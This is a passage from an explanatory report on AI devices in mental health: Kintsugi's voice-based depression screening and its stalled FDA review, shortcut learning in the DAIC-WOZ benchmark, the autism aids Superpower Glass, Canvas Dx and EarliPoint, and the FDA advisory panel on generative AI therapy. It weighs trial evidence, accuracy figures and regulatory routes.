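Even good results would not have covered some important patients. The study excluded anyone who had ever had a stroke or a traumatic brain injury, along with heavy smokers and people whose voice disorders affected their speech. According to the registration for the first study, the reason is that conditions such as Parkinson's disease and stroke "may lead to false signal of depression or anxiety". These exclusions are reasonable in a trial, but software that runs in the background on every call will also score these people unless someone builds a way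 to exclude them.

Chang objected that the interview is itself "a little bit shaky" and gave its kappa as 0.28, without citing a source. Kappa measures how far two clinicians agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Field trials of the DSM-5 manual found the same value for major depression, but the clinicians used their ordinary interviews, which are less standardised than the SCID-5. Still, she is right that when the reference standard is unreliable, even an excellent product will seem to make mistakes. The usual remedy is to have several experts settle doubtful cases, and Kintsugi discussed such a process with the FDA in 2024.

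Agreement with the interview would still not have shown that patients fare better. A flag helps only if the clinician acts on it and the patient can get treatment, accepts it and benefits from it. False positives can lead to needless prescriptions. To find out whether the benefits outweigh the harms, researchers would have to assign some clinics to use the software and others to carry on as before, then compare patients' symptoms months later.

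Kintsugi gave the FDA's committee a case study from Dreavita, a behavioural health company, in which the software picked up depression in a veteran on his first visit, which was for post-traumatic stress. Chang said about half as many patients dropped out after Dreavita began telling new patients how many visits each therapist's patients typically needed to feel better. She described no comparison group, and patients who stay in therapy have not necessarily improved. Knowing what to expect may have kept patients coming even if the voice scores behind the estimates were inaccurate.

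### Shortcuts in recorded speech

A model can score well on a dataset by learning a feature that correlates with depression in those recordings but has little to do with the illness. This is called shortcut learning. The best-documented example in this field comes from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews that researchers have used as a benchmark for about a decade.

The interviewer in DAIC-WOZ is Ellie, an animated character controlled by a person in another room. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) explains that Ellie uses a fixed set of 191 prompts, which the designers hoped would reduce differences between interviews. The depression labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire similar to the PHQ-9.

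Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that some models were learning from Ellie's questions. In *DAIC-WOZ*, they trained two kinds of text model, each in one version that read only the participant's words and another that read only Ellie's. Both kinds identified depressed people at least as well from Ellie's words alone as from the participants'. The first kind had an F1 score of 0.84 with Ellie's words and 0.72 with the participants', and the second kind scored 0.88 and 0.85.

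The explanation lay in the second half of the interviews, where Ellie asked about the participant's history of mental illness. When someone said they had once been diagnosed with depression, Ellie asked how long ago, and whether they still went to therapy. A model could learn to associate these follow-up questions with depression. When Burdisso and colleagues gave one model only the second half of Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. With only the first half, it scored 0.60. They reached 0.90, the best text-only result on the dataset at the time, by combining the participant and Ellie versions of the second model. They presented this result as a warning about using the interviewer's prompts to detect depression.

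These models used transcripts, so the finding does not show that Kintsugi's software relied on cues from an interviewer. Its training recordings contained one person answering a neutral question, with no interviewer present. The risk does arise when a product analyzes a real consultation. A doctor who suspects depression may soften her voice or leave longer silences. If the software fails to separate the two speakers, its result could reflect her suspicion while appearing to be independent evidence.

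Kintsugi's software may also have used the pitch of a voice as a shortcut. Depression is more common among women, so a model can treat a higher voice as a sign of it. Mazur and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Their software flagged 74% of women and 59% of men above the PHQ-9 cut-off, and 31% of women and 16% of men below it. It was detecting more than sex, since it flagged men above the cut-off far more often than men below it. But it wrongly flagged women about twice as often as men, and it missed a larger share of the men above the cut-off than of the women.

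The model's design may have made this shortcut easier to learn. Besides ordinary measures of sound, Mazur and colleagues gave the model a "speaker embedding", a list of 512 numbers that software normally uses to tell voices apart. It can carry information about sex and age. The team balanced the training and test sets to have similar mixes of people, but this does not remove a shortcut that works equally well in both. Women also outnumbered men in the training data by more than two to one, which could explain part of the gap without any shortcut. A developer could test these explanations by retraining the model without the embedding, on equal numbers of men and women with matched questionnaire scores, and checking whether the gap closes.

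Public benchmarks are too small to settle such questions. The DAIC-WOZ evaluation set that Burdisso and colleagues used includes only 12 depressed people, so reclassifying one of them changes sensitivity by 8 percentage points. Partly for this reason, *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) treats the dataset only as a controlled benchmark. It also excludes ten sessions with known faults. A vendor's high score on DAIC-WOZ should carry little weight with a clinic.

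### Four years with the FDA

Kintsugi planned to use the De Novo route, through which the FDA authorises low- or moderate-risk devices that have no existing equivalent. Accounts of what happened conflict. Nico's *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed startups, describes nearly four years of waiting for clearance. Hart's (2026) article for The Verge, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reports that the company failed to secure clearance in time. Readers of either account could conclude that the FDA had an application and delayed its decision.

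The hearing documents suggest that Kintsugi had not yet filed. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls the submission "upcoming", although Kintsugi's slides refer to the pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which sounds like a finished filing. The FDA could not have accepted a submission that day anyway. Eglovitch (2025) reported in *Shutdown* that the agency had stopped taking submissions that required a fee when the federal government shut down on 1 October.

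The evidence indicates that Kintsugi did not file a De Novo request in the three months between the hearing and its closure either, which would mean the FDA had no request to delay or refuse. Hart writes that the money ran out while Kintsugi was "waiting for its final submission". *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, states that Kintsugi never got to file.

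Kintsugi went through four rounds of pre-submission, in which a company sends the FDA its plans and gets feedback before it applies. Each round included a one-hour meeting. In 2022, Kintsugi and the FDA discussed whether De Novo was the right route and what should count as the true diagnosis. The 2023 meeting covered the pilot results and the design of the pivotal study, and the 2024 meeting covered the minimum acceptable accuracy. In 2025 they discussed whether the software was clinically useful and gave consistent results, and whether clinicians could use it correctly.

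Chang called the process thoughtful and rigorous but too slow. Each cycle took a hundred days or more, and she told Hart that much of the time went to teaching the regulator about AI. Hart adds that the rules suit devices that stay the same after approval, whereas AI models would keep changing if allowed to. According to Nico, the company had spent more than $16 million on the process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Chang told the committee that depression and suicide had kept rising in the meantime, and she urged against letting the pursuit of perfection delay progress.

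Innolitics adds that a regulator should take into account the people who go undiagnosed while a useful product is off the market. It also says the FDA asks for more evidence before authorisation because companies often promise to collect it afterwards but have little reason to do so once they are selling the product.

There is a good case for that caution here. At the hearing, an FDA official listed the risks of diagnostic tools for mental health, including wrong outputs, delays in detecting a crisis and inappropriate treatment. Kintsugi's published figures imply that about three in four flags would be false at 10% prevalence. The published study also leaves open all the questions the FDA raised in 2025. The agency already has a procedure that lets developers agree future model updates with it in advance.

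Shorter gaps between meetings might have kept Kintsugi in business long enough to finish the authorisation process, and the FDA could shorten those gaps without requiring less evidence. Dropping the interview study, however, would have left clinics buying a product whose published accuracy was based entirely on volunteers' questionnaires. Even authorisation might not have saved the company. Innolitics notes that Pear Therapeutics, which had three authorised digital treatments, went bankrupt in 2023 because its revenue covered less than a tenth of its expenses.

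### Who holds the safety case for a free model?

Kintsugi announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory (2026). In the farewell letter *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang described the release of the company's work as a $30 million gift to the mental health community. The company withheld some technology, including software that detects synthetic voices, but anyone can now download its depression and anxiety model under a licence that permits commercial use and modification.

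The free model is a successor to the one in the Annals study, according to Abramenko, Stein and Vaz in *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*. They built it on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and trained and tested it on recordings from about 35,000 people. It works best with at least 30 seconds of speech. They call it "clinical-grade" and list clinical decision support and continuous monitoring among its intended uses. They also warn against using it for diagnosis without a clinician, and say it is only for recordings of one person speaking English. Kintsugi had told the FDA's committee that its product was "language-agnostic".

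Kintsugi released a table of scores, questionnaire results and demographic details, called *dam-dataset*, to help users choose their own thresholds. Users can also check accuracy separately for men and women, or for older people, which few vendors allow. The table contains no audio, for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot run the model on the original recordings to confirm the scores.

A safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, so whoever deploys the downloaded model has to define both. A hospital must decide who will be screened, where to set the threshold, who will see the result and what they will do about it, and must then test the whole process on its own patients. A company that sells an app built on the model has the same job, plus the legal duties of a device manufacturer if the app has a medical purpose. Kintsugi's files can provide some of the evidence, but Nicholas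 Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect.

Monitoring is harder to replace. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault can warn its customers or withdraw the product, but Kintsugi has no customers any more and no list of who has downloaded the files. Someone has already published *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, a compressed copy of the model that can run on small devices, and refers users to the original description for the intended use and limitations. Compression can change a model's scores slightly, so the old thresholds need rechecking. If an app maker uses the copy, three parties will have shaped the product, but only the app maker can test it on the people who will use it.

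Hart also suggests that employers or insurers might use the model to look for depression. Chang replied that the organisations with the most to gain from misuse face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse is the more realistic risk. She may be right about large insurers, which have lawyers and regulators to worry about, but her argument does not apply to a small recruitment firm or a private school. A programmer can run the model with a few lines of code and get a number that corresponds to "severe depression", whether or not the speaker agreed to the test.

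### Voice products on sale in 2026

Other companies have carried on. In June 2026 the Utah company Canary Speech (2026) announced that Canary Ambient, which provides voice readings during telehealth visits, was available in Zoom's app marketplace. Kintsugi had a similar use in mind.

Some developers analyse the words as well. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Ellipsis Health that uses both the sound and the content of speech. They tested it in an organisation that both insures and treats patients, which is a more realistic setting than a survey of paid volunteers. Words carry a good deal of information about depression, but they also bring back the DAIC-WOZ problem. If a patient mentions her antidepressants, the model can use that to identify her as depressed, and it may do much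 worse with undiagnosed patients, the people screening is meant to find.

A clinic cannot assume that a voice product on the market has been through the review Kintsugi was preparing for. Innolitics complains that companies can avoid that review by selling a similar tool for "general wellness", or by adding a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis. In early 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision support software, as part of what it called an effort to "cut unnecessary regulation" (quoted in Danzis and Dworkin, 2026, *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*). A clinic should ask the vendor which route the product took, and request figures for its accuracy against a clinical interview in patients like the clinic's own.

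Those figures will matter even more if the products move onto hospital wards, as Canary Speech's chief executive expects in *2027 Trends in Vocal Biomarkers and Ambient Listening to Watch* (O'Connell, 2026). Many inpatients have had strokes, smoke heavily or are hoarse from a breathing tube. Kintsugi excluded such people from its trials because their voices could cause errors in the software's results.

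## Autism: emotion-cueing glasses and diagnosis aids

Kintsugi appears to have closed without publishing a comparison of its software with clinicians' diagnoses. The makers of two autism diagnosis aids have published such comparisons and obtained FDA authorisation. A Stanford team has tested an emotion-sensing product for autistic children in a randomised trial.

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and involves repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Many autistic children find other people's expressions hard to read, and Superpower Glass, a Stanford product, is meant to help.

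### Superpower Glass

Superpower Glass analyses the people around the user, whereas most emotion-sensing products analyse the user. The child wears Google Glass, spectacles with a small camera and display, linked to a smartphone app. When the child looks at a parent, the software classifies the parent's expression and gives the child a cue in real time. According to *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning*, the researchers designed the product with autistic children and their parents, starting from storyboards and rough prototypes.

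In an early home study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, questionnaire scores for social difficulties fell, and 12 of 14 families reported more eye contact. The study had no comparison group. Families had the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks, and children who had them longer did not improve measurably more. The researchers suggested that the glasses might work equally well however long a child had them, but the same pattern would appear if the glasses did nothing and parents had expected progress.

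The randomised trial, published in JAMA Pediatrics in March 2019, added a comparison group. It enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a therapy that rewards desired behaviours. The researchers assigned 40 to use the glasses alongside ABA and 31 to continue with ABA alone. Psychiatric News (2019) reported that the glasses group were to wear them for 20 minutes four times a week, three times with family and once with their therapist. This schedule adds up to eight hours over six weeks.

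The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland scales, which rate everyday skills. These scores have a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so the advantage was a little under a third of a standard deviation. The researchers called it comparable to the gains from standard therapy. The P value was 0.005, so if the glasses had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such trials. The reported spread of 1.62 points fits that P value only if it is a standard error, in which case the true advantage is plausibly between about 1 and 8 points.

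The trial had four main outcomes, so the researchers used a stricter threshold for significance, 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. All four results favoured the glasses, but only the Vineland result met this threshold.

Families could not be blinded because the control group had neither the glasses nor a substitute. This could bias scores on the Vineland, which normally relies on a parent's account of the child. A parent who has spent six weeks helping a child use a promising new device may be inclined to see progress.

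The children with glasses also got up to 80 minutes a week of structured attention that the control group did not. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of spending that time face to face. Giving the control group glasses with the cues switched off would have helped separate the two. The researchers thought the gain might come from looking at faces more, recognising emotions better, or both. If it came from looking at faces more, the glasses could have helped even if the software often mislabelled expressions.

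The researchers analysed the results by intention to treat, which counts all children in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped using the glasses. Any missing scores still have to be estimated. A more serious gap is that a second assessment had no control data, so it is not known whether the advantage over the control group lasted. Children who had used the glasses made further gains on two measures at that assessment, but the researchers said they could not "rule out a practice effect", as quoted in HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism*. The trial included only eight girls, so it provides little evidence about girls.

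Superpower Glass was not on sale when the trial was published, according to OrthoAtlanta's *Smartphone App May Boost Social Skills in Kids With Autism*, and it does not seem to have reached the market since. In 2021 Cognoa, which makes the diagnosis aid Canvas Dx, was still developing a digital treatment for autism, MedTech Dive reported. This treatment may have been a version of the glasses, since Dennis Wall, the trial's senior researcher, also worked on Canvas Dx. Google stopped selling Glass in 2023, so anyone who revived Superpower Glass would need new hardware and would have to test the product again.

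### Canvas Dx and its abstention rule

Of the two authorised diagnosis aids, Canvas Dx uses descriptions of a child's behaviour and EarliPoint uses the direction of a child's gaze. Their makers do not claim that either one reads emotion, so researchers can compare the results with a specialist's diagnosis without first settling whether feelings can be read from faces.

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 months to 6 years whose parent or doctor is worried about their development. In the United States, these families may wait up to 18 months to see a specialist. The product is meant to let an ordinary paediatrician or family doctor diagnose the clearer cases of autism. A parent fills in a questionnaire and uploads two short home videos. Trained analysts watch the videos and answer questions about the child's behaviour, and the doctor fills in another questionnaire. An algorithm then combines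 the 64 answers into a score between 1 and 6.

Canvas Dx gives a positive result for autism when the score is above an upper threshold and a negative result when it is below a lower one. If the score falls in between, Canvas Dx abstains, giving no result.

Megerian, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism*, tested the device at 14 sites in six states. Several authors had ties to Cognoa. Of 711 children enrolled, 425 completed the study, partly because the pandemic closed nine of the sites. A specialist examined each child, and a second specialist independently reviewed the case. They disagreed about 21% of the children, and a third specialist decided those cases. Neither the families nor the doctors knew what the software had concluded.

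Canvas Dx gave a definite answer for 135 of the 425 children, or 32%. Of its positive results, 80.8% were correct, as were 98.3% of its negative results. Before the study, the company and the FDA had agreed on minimums of 65% for positive results and 85% for negative results, and the company then used other data to set thresholds that would meet them. Those thresholds partly explain why 68% of the children got no definite answer, because setting them further apart reduces errors but leaves more children without an answer.

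The table shows the effect by comparing Canvas Dx with EarliPoint, which gave a positive or negative result to every child in its main study for whom the eye tracking worked.

| Specialists' diagnosis | Product's result | Canvas Dx | EarliPoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | Positive | 63 | 157 |
| Autism | Negative | 1 | 64 |
| Autism | None | 58 | 0 |
| No autism | Negative | 56 | 205 |
| No autism | Positive | 15 | 49 |
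| No autism | None | 232 | 0 |

The studies recruited different children, so the table does not show which product is better. Canvas Dx avoided errors largely by giving no result. Its sensitivity of 98.4% covers only the autistic children who got a result. It correctly identified 52% of all the autistic children (63 of 122).

The false positive rate also depends on which children are counted. In its 2021 announcement, the FDA reported false positives in 15 of 303 children without autism, or 5%. Only 71 of those 303 children received an answer, and among them the rate was 21%. A doctor needs both figures, along with the abstention rate.

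Megerian and colleagues say that without abstention, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These are worst-case figures because they count all 290 abstentions as wrong, and the software would get some of those cases right if it had to choose.

Withholding a result makes Canvas Dx safer only if the doctor responds properly. Of the children who received no result, one in five were autistic, and most of the others had another developmental condition. A doctor who took "no result" to mean "nothing wrong" would miss these diagnoses. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, advises further standardised testing for children without a result.

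The product now sorts indeterminate results into low, moderate and high categories. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports that only 35% of children in the high category were autistic in the data used to develop it. A parent could easily misread "high" as meaning that autism is probable.

Abstentions have been less common in later use. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites data on 254 cases after the product went on sale. In those cases, 63% got a definite answer, and 92.4% of positive results were correct. A different mix of children may explain much of the drop in abstentions, since Megerian and colleagues expected fewer where more children are autistic. Resnik and colleagues tried Canvas Dx at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC, where 19 of 28 children were autistic. It gave 22 definite answers, 20 of them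 correct. Only five of those 22 children did not have autism, so the plausible range for specificity is wide, from 38% to 96%.

The thresholds can also change, because the FDA (2025) has cleared a plan that lets Cognoa adjust them, retrain the model and add questions within agreed limits. One stated aim is to give more children a definite answer while maintaining or improving the predictive values. Cognoa did no new clinical testing for that submission, though the plan requires the company to evaluate each change. A clinic should ask which version it is using and how often that version gives no definite answer.

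### EarliPoint

EarliPoint shows a child videos of other children interacting while an eye tracker records where the child looks. The session lasts about ten minutes, and a report follows soon after. Two of its inventors, Ami Klin and Warren Jones, founded EarliTec, the company that sells it.

*Eye-Tracking-Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis* (2023) tested eye tracking as an aid to diagnosing autism in children aged 16 to 30 months at six specialist centres. The eye tracking worked for 475 of the 499 children enrolled, and the staff running it did not know the clinicians' diagnoses. Sensitivity was 71.0% and specificity was 80.7%. Among the 335 children whose diagnosis the clinicians were certain about, sensitivity was 78.0% and specificity was 85.4%.

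The higher figures leave out 140 harder cases, in which the clinicians were unsure of the diagnosis. The full counts imply that sensitivity in these cases was about 56% and specificity about 68%. Some of the apparent errors may have been the clinicians' rather than EarliPoint's. Even so, clinicians would most want a second opinion on these children, and the study gives little reason to rely on EarliPoint's.

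In The Transmitter's *Tablet-based tool to spot autism validated in two studies* (2023), the paediatrician Lonnie Zwaigenbaum, who was not involved in the research, said that established diagnostic tests for this age group do better than EarliPoint. Their sensitivity and specificity range from 80% to 90%. He acknowledged that EarliPoint is easier to use and needs no specialist clinical training, but warned that it had not been evaluated for screening, which means testing children whether or not anyone is worried about them.

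The FDA at first limited EarliPoint to specialist developmental centres. The FDA (2025) then removed that limit based on the same clinical data. In its application, EarliTec had described the change as a clarification. But 46.5% of the children in the study were autistic. If 29% were, as in the Canvas Dx study, the share of positive results that were correct would fall from 76% to about 60%, assuming sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Testing EarliPoint in general clinics is the only way to find out whether they would.

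In March 2026 the FDA extended EarliPoint's clearance to children up to age 7 and allowed a new "borderline" result. The clearance summary in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* gives a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 78.6% for the older children. Those figures cover 369 of 589 children, excluding 112 with uncertain diagnoses and another 108 with borderline results. Counting borderline results as negative lowers sensitivity to 63.5% and raises specificity to 84.5%.

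### The evidence the FDA requires

When the FDA authorised Canvas Dx through the De Novo route in June 2021, it created a new type of device, the paediatric autism diagnosis aid. It also set special controls, the requirements that every product of this type must meet. As published in the Federal Register (2022), they require:

- clinical testing under the expected conditions of use, against a reference method of diagnosis, with sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values
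- software verification, validation and hazard analysis, including a detailed description of the algorithm and a cybersecurity assessment
- a usability assessment showing that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly
- labelling that explains every output, summarises the clinical results, describes how the developer chose the cut-offs, lists adverse events and states that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic

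The FDA also matched these requirements to hazards, much as a safety case does. A false positive could lead to unsuitable treatment and delay the diagnosis of another condition, while a false negative could delay help. Clinical testing, software checks and labelling address both risks. Doctors might also misread a correct output, so the FDA requires usability testing as well as clear labelling. In Cognoa's usability study, doctors worked through simulated cases, and all could explain what each type of result meant. This is useful evidence, but doctors have more time to think in a simulation than in a busy clinic.

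The rules set no minimum accuracy. They do not require separate results for girls or ethnic minorities, or evidence that children fare better after using the device. Megerian and colleagues looked for differences by sex, race and income and found none, but the groups were small. For example, Canvas Dx gave a definite answer for only 13 autistic girls and correctly identified 12 of them.

A later developer can use a simpler route by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. FDA's device database, *TPLC*, lists only Cognoa and EarliTec under this device type. An FDA official cited such aids as existing examples at the November 2025 hearing on generative AI devices. Cognoa's authorisation took seven months from its formal request, not counting earlier discussions, so the De Novo route can be reasonably quick once a developer has completed the clinical study.

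### Objections from autistic people

Many autistic people and researchers regard autism as a natural form of human variation, a view known as neurodiversity. They object to training autistic children to look and react like other children, because it can teach them to hide distress and suppress movements that calm them. Autistic adults often call this masking and describe it as exhausting. Surveys have linked it to depression and suicidal thoughts, but they cannot show which causes which.

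In the early study of Superpower Glass, the researchers treated more eye contact as a sign of success. But some autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable or even painful, and some listen better when they look away. A higher Vineland score is open to a similar objection because it can show that a child is doing more socially but not that the child is happier.

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other, which he called the double empathy problem. On this view, glasses that train only the autistic child make that child do all the work of understanding. They may also teach the child to interpret expressions too simply, since a scowling parent may only be concentrating. The software may be even worse at reading an autistic parent's face.

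Defenders of such glasses can reply that understanding an expression is different from imitating it. A child who learns that her father looks annoyed does not have to change her own face, and may be glad to know. Some children want this help, and missing a teacher's anger or a bully's mockery can harm them. This is a good defence of cues that a child can switch off at will, but a weaker one of Superpower Glass as tested, because the researchers also wanted children to look at faces more.

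Autistic children helped to design the product, which is better than designing it without them, but helping to choose an interface didn't let them decide whether the training is worthwhile. In future trials, researchers should ask the children whether the sessions were unpleasant, let them take the glasses off, and record how often they do. Children aged 6 to 12 can answer such questions, with pictures or other support if they speak little.

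Diagnosis aids raise a different question, since a diagnosis can bring support without requiring a child to act less autistic. But the FDA's case for Canvas Dx depended partly on the treatment that follows. The agency reasoned that children wrongly treated for autism "may still receive some benefit from these interventions". Critics of behavioural therapy would dispute that it benefits even autistic children. According to the decision summary, Cognoa's submission included no specific information on patients' perspectives.

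## The FDA panel on AI devices for mental health

Canvas Dx and EarliPoint leave the diagnosis to a doctor. On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how it should judge software that gives therapy with no therapist present and might later make diagnoses too. These products use generative AI, which composes a new reply each time, so nobody can test every possible output in advance. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2025), the committee provides advice and recommendations. These do not bind the agency.

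The chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness. That left out general-purpose chatbots, although several speakers pointed out that many people already use them for emotional support.

### One reluctant patient, then everyone else

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that the agency gave the panel. A doctor has diagnosed major depression in a patient who is often tearful and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes a device that uses a large language model to imitate conversation with a therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. The device is for adults aged 22 or over who are not in therapy.

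Panel members thought such a device could bring help earlier, especially in rural areas. They worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or encourage overuse. They wanted a clinician to first check the patient for physical causes, such as a metabolic condition, and agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse.

The FDA then asked about wider uses. According to the FDA's minutes, the panel considered all of them riskier than the original one.

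| Proposed use | The panel's main demands |
|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for adults with diagnosed depression | Controls stronger than a waiting list; measures of daily functioning; monitoring after sale |
| Over-the-counter therapy for people already diagnosed | Mild depression only; results as good as supervised use; proof of diagnosis; long-term safety data |
| Over-the-counter diagnosis and treatment of depression, with no clinician | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; tested ways to rule out other illnesses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or call for help |
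| The same for several conditions related to sadness | Several layers of assessment; validated measures from more than one kind of signal; long-term research |
| Any use by people aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials run by specialists; separate development for each age group; continuous clinical oversight for prescribed use |

The demands rose because each change removed someone who might catch a mistake. A doctor who prescribes a device has already made the diagnosis and can check on the patient's progress. Over-the-counter sale removes that doctor, and autonomous diagnosis removes the only person who would have noticed that a patient's apparent depression was a thyroid disorder. The panel said that current AI systems could not reliably rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thinking.

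The panel wanted stronger evidence for devices used by young people, even when prescribed. Members cited developing brains, the role of parents and the known harms of heavy screen use, and were very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous version. They also feared that poorer children would get software while others saw clinicians. The FDA's age limit matters to universities because a counselling service would have students on both sides of it, and a trial in adults of 22 and over would not cover most undergraduates.

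### Evidence before and after sale

Much of the discussion about trials concerned the control group. Many studies of mental health apps compare users with people on a waiting list. People on the list know they are getting nothing, while app users expect to improve, so the comparison favours the app. The psychiatrist John Torous, a panel member, raised this problem with an organisation that evaluates such products, and the panel concluded that waiting lists may not be ideal. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth presented a randomised trial of his chatbot, Therabot, which used a waiting-list control group and reported strong improvements in depression and anxiety.

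The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that mental health trials typically use a sham or an active control because many patients improve on a placebo. A good sham matches the product in everything except the part meant to treat the illness. This is hard to build for a chatbot, because a sham that chats sympathetically but offers no therapy might still help people. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI* raises the related problem of blinding participants when the style of conversation is part of the treatment.

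Comparing the device with no therapy makes some sense, because the patient in the FDA's scenario has refused therapy. But people on a trial's waiting list want treatment and may put off seeking it elsewhere, so ordinary care from the prescribing doctor would be a fairer comparison for this patient. A product meant to replace a therapist needs to be compared with therapists.

The panel also wanted trials to measure how well people function and other patient-reported outcomes, in addition to the PHQ-9 questionnaire. It recommended that trials exclude as few people as possible and that testing begin under clinical supervision. For the over-the-counter versions, members asked for independent investigators to run trials over a substantial period, but did not say how long.

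Another demand was for the false-negative rate for safety events, meaning the share of crises the device misses. This is difficult to measure because crises are rare. If 1% of users have a crisis during a trial of 300 people, there will be three crises, and a device that misses half of all crises still has a one in eight chance of catching all three. To be 95% confident that the device catches at least nine in ten, the developer would need 29 crises without a miss, which would take about 2,900 users. Simulated crises can help find faults sooner, but an actor or a language model playing a suicidal patient may be easier for the device to recognise than a real patient.

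The panel wanted developers to keep collecting the kinds of evidence they had gathered before sale once a product was on the market. Developers should watch for drift, a change in performance over time, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report adverse events. They should also track how much people use the product. Heavy use could mean that the product is helping or that the patient has become dependent on it, so developers should interpret usage figures alongside symptom scores.

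### Voice, face and movement as inputs

The panel listed analysis of voice, facial expressions and physical activity among the possible benefits of these devices. A therapy chatbot that used these inputs would be an emotion-sensing product. For the version that diagnoses several conditions, members wanted validated biomarkers from several kinds of signal, so the FDA should not expect developers to add a camera unless there is evidence that its readings are accurate.

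The developer would first have to test each reading against a suitable reference standard in depressed patients, including those whose medication affects their faces or voices. An accurate reading might still make the therapy worse, for example if the chatbot keeps telling a patient that she sounds sad. A trial could test this by giving one group the full product and another a text-only version. If both groups do equally well, the sensors have added privacy risks and new ways to fail without improving the therapy.

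The signals will also sometimes disagree, as when a patient types that she is fine in a week when she has barely left the house. Imagine two signals that each detect a crisis with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and whose errors are independent. Among 1,000 users, 10 of them in crisis, the developer's rule for combining the signals makes a large difference:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Crises caught | False alarms |
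|---|---|---|
| One signal used alone | 8 | 99 |
| Either signal | 9.6 | 188 |
| Both signals | 6.4 | 10 |

Neither combination is better in every respect, and the two signals' errors would probably not be independent. A sedating drug can flatten both facial expression and voice, so the second signal may miss the same patients as the first. The developer therefore needs to test the combined product, and test it again when a new phone changes how the microphone filters sound.

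### Faster routes or harder tests

Sixteen presentations from the public followed the morning's talks. Some developers asked the FDA to move faster. The head of CooperSoft, a small digital health company, wanted the agency to expand its De Novo and Breakthrough Devices programmes, lower fees for small businesses and reconsider oversight that assesses the firm as well as the product. Grace Chang of Kintsugi also complained of long review cycles.

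Slingshot AI, whose app Ash offers support with stress and relationships and is sold as a wellness product, asked for regulatory restraint. The psychologist Thomas Hull, speaking for the company, argued that people are turning to generative AI because they cannot get other help, and that well-designed products can benefit them at low risk. He thought existing FDA rules already dealt with the main risks. When Torous asked how users would know that the app was not medical care, Hull cited its repeated notices that it cannot diagnose.

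Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wanted rigorous clinical trials for any AI therapy tool. He opposed autonomous AI therapy for children and adolescents until developers had proved it safe and effective in adults. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, wanted randomised trials. She objected to the use of 510(k), a simpler review route for products equivalent to an existing device. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning to seek it.

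Hull's point about need is reasonable, and a purpose-built app may well be safer than the general chatbot someone would otherwise use. But his argument depends on users staying at low risk. Zuckerman objected that they may not, because someone who downloads a wellness app after a break-up can be in crisis a few weeks later, when the product is still only a wellness app. Notices cannot solve that problem, and another panel member, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminders could overcome people's tendency to trust machines.

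The speakers also disagreed about when to deal with drift. Abrams said the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and he wanted drift analysis to be part of the review before approval. Zuckerman thought a system that keeps changing was nearly impossible to evaluate, especially for an understaffed agency. Jacobson proposed that developers test their own products continually while the FDA audits their methods. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to require an interface that would let outsiders run their own tests, including simulated crises.

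No trial can show how a product will behave after two years of updates. But before approval, a developer can run the same difficult conversations through several past versions, publish how much the responses varied, and commit to withdrawing any update that falls below a set standard. The FDA already accepts plans for future changes, and could make this testing a condition of accepting them. That would meet much of Abrams's demand while still allowing updates. It would not address his other concern, that a company whose autonomous product harms someone may use the FDA's authorisation to defend itself.

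### The line between wellness and medicine

Whether a product is a medical device under American law depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also does not enforce its device requirements for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with psychiatric conditions when they feel more anxious.

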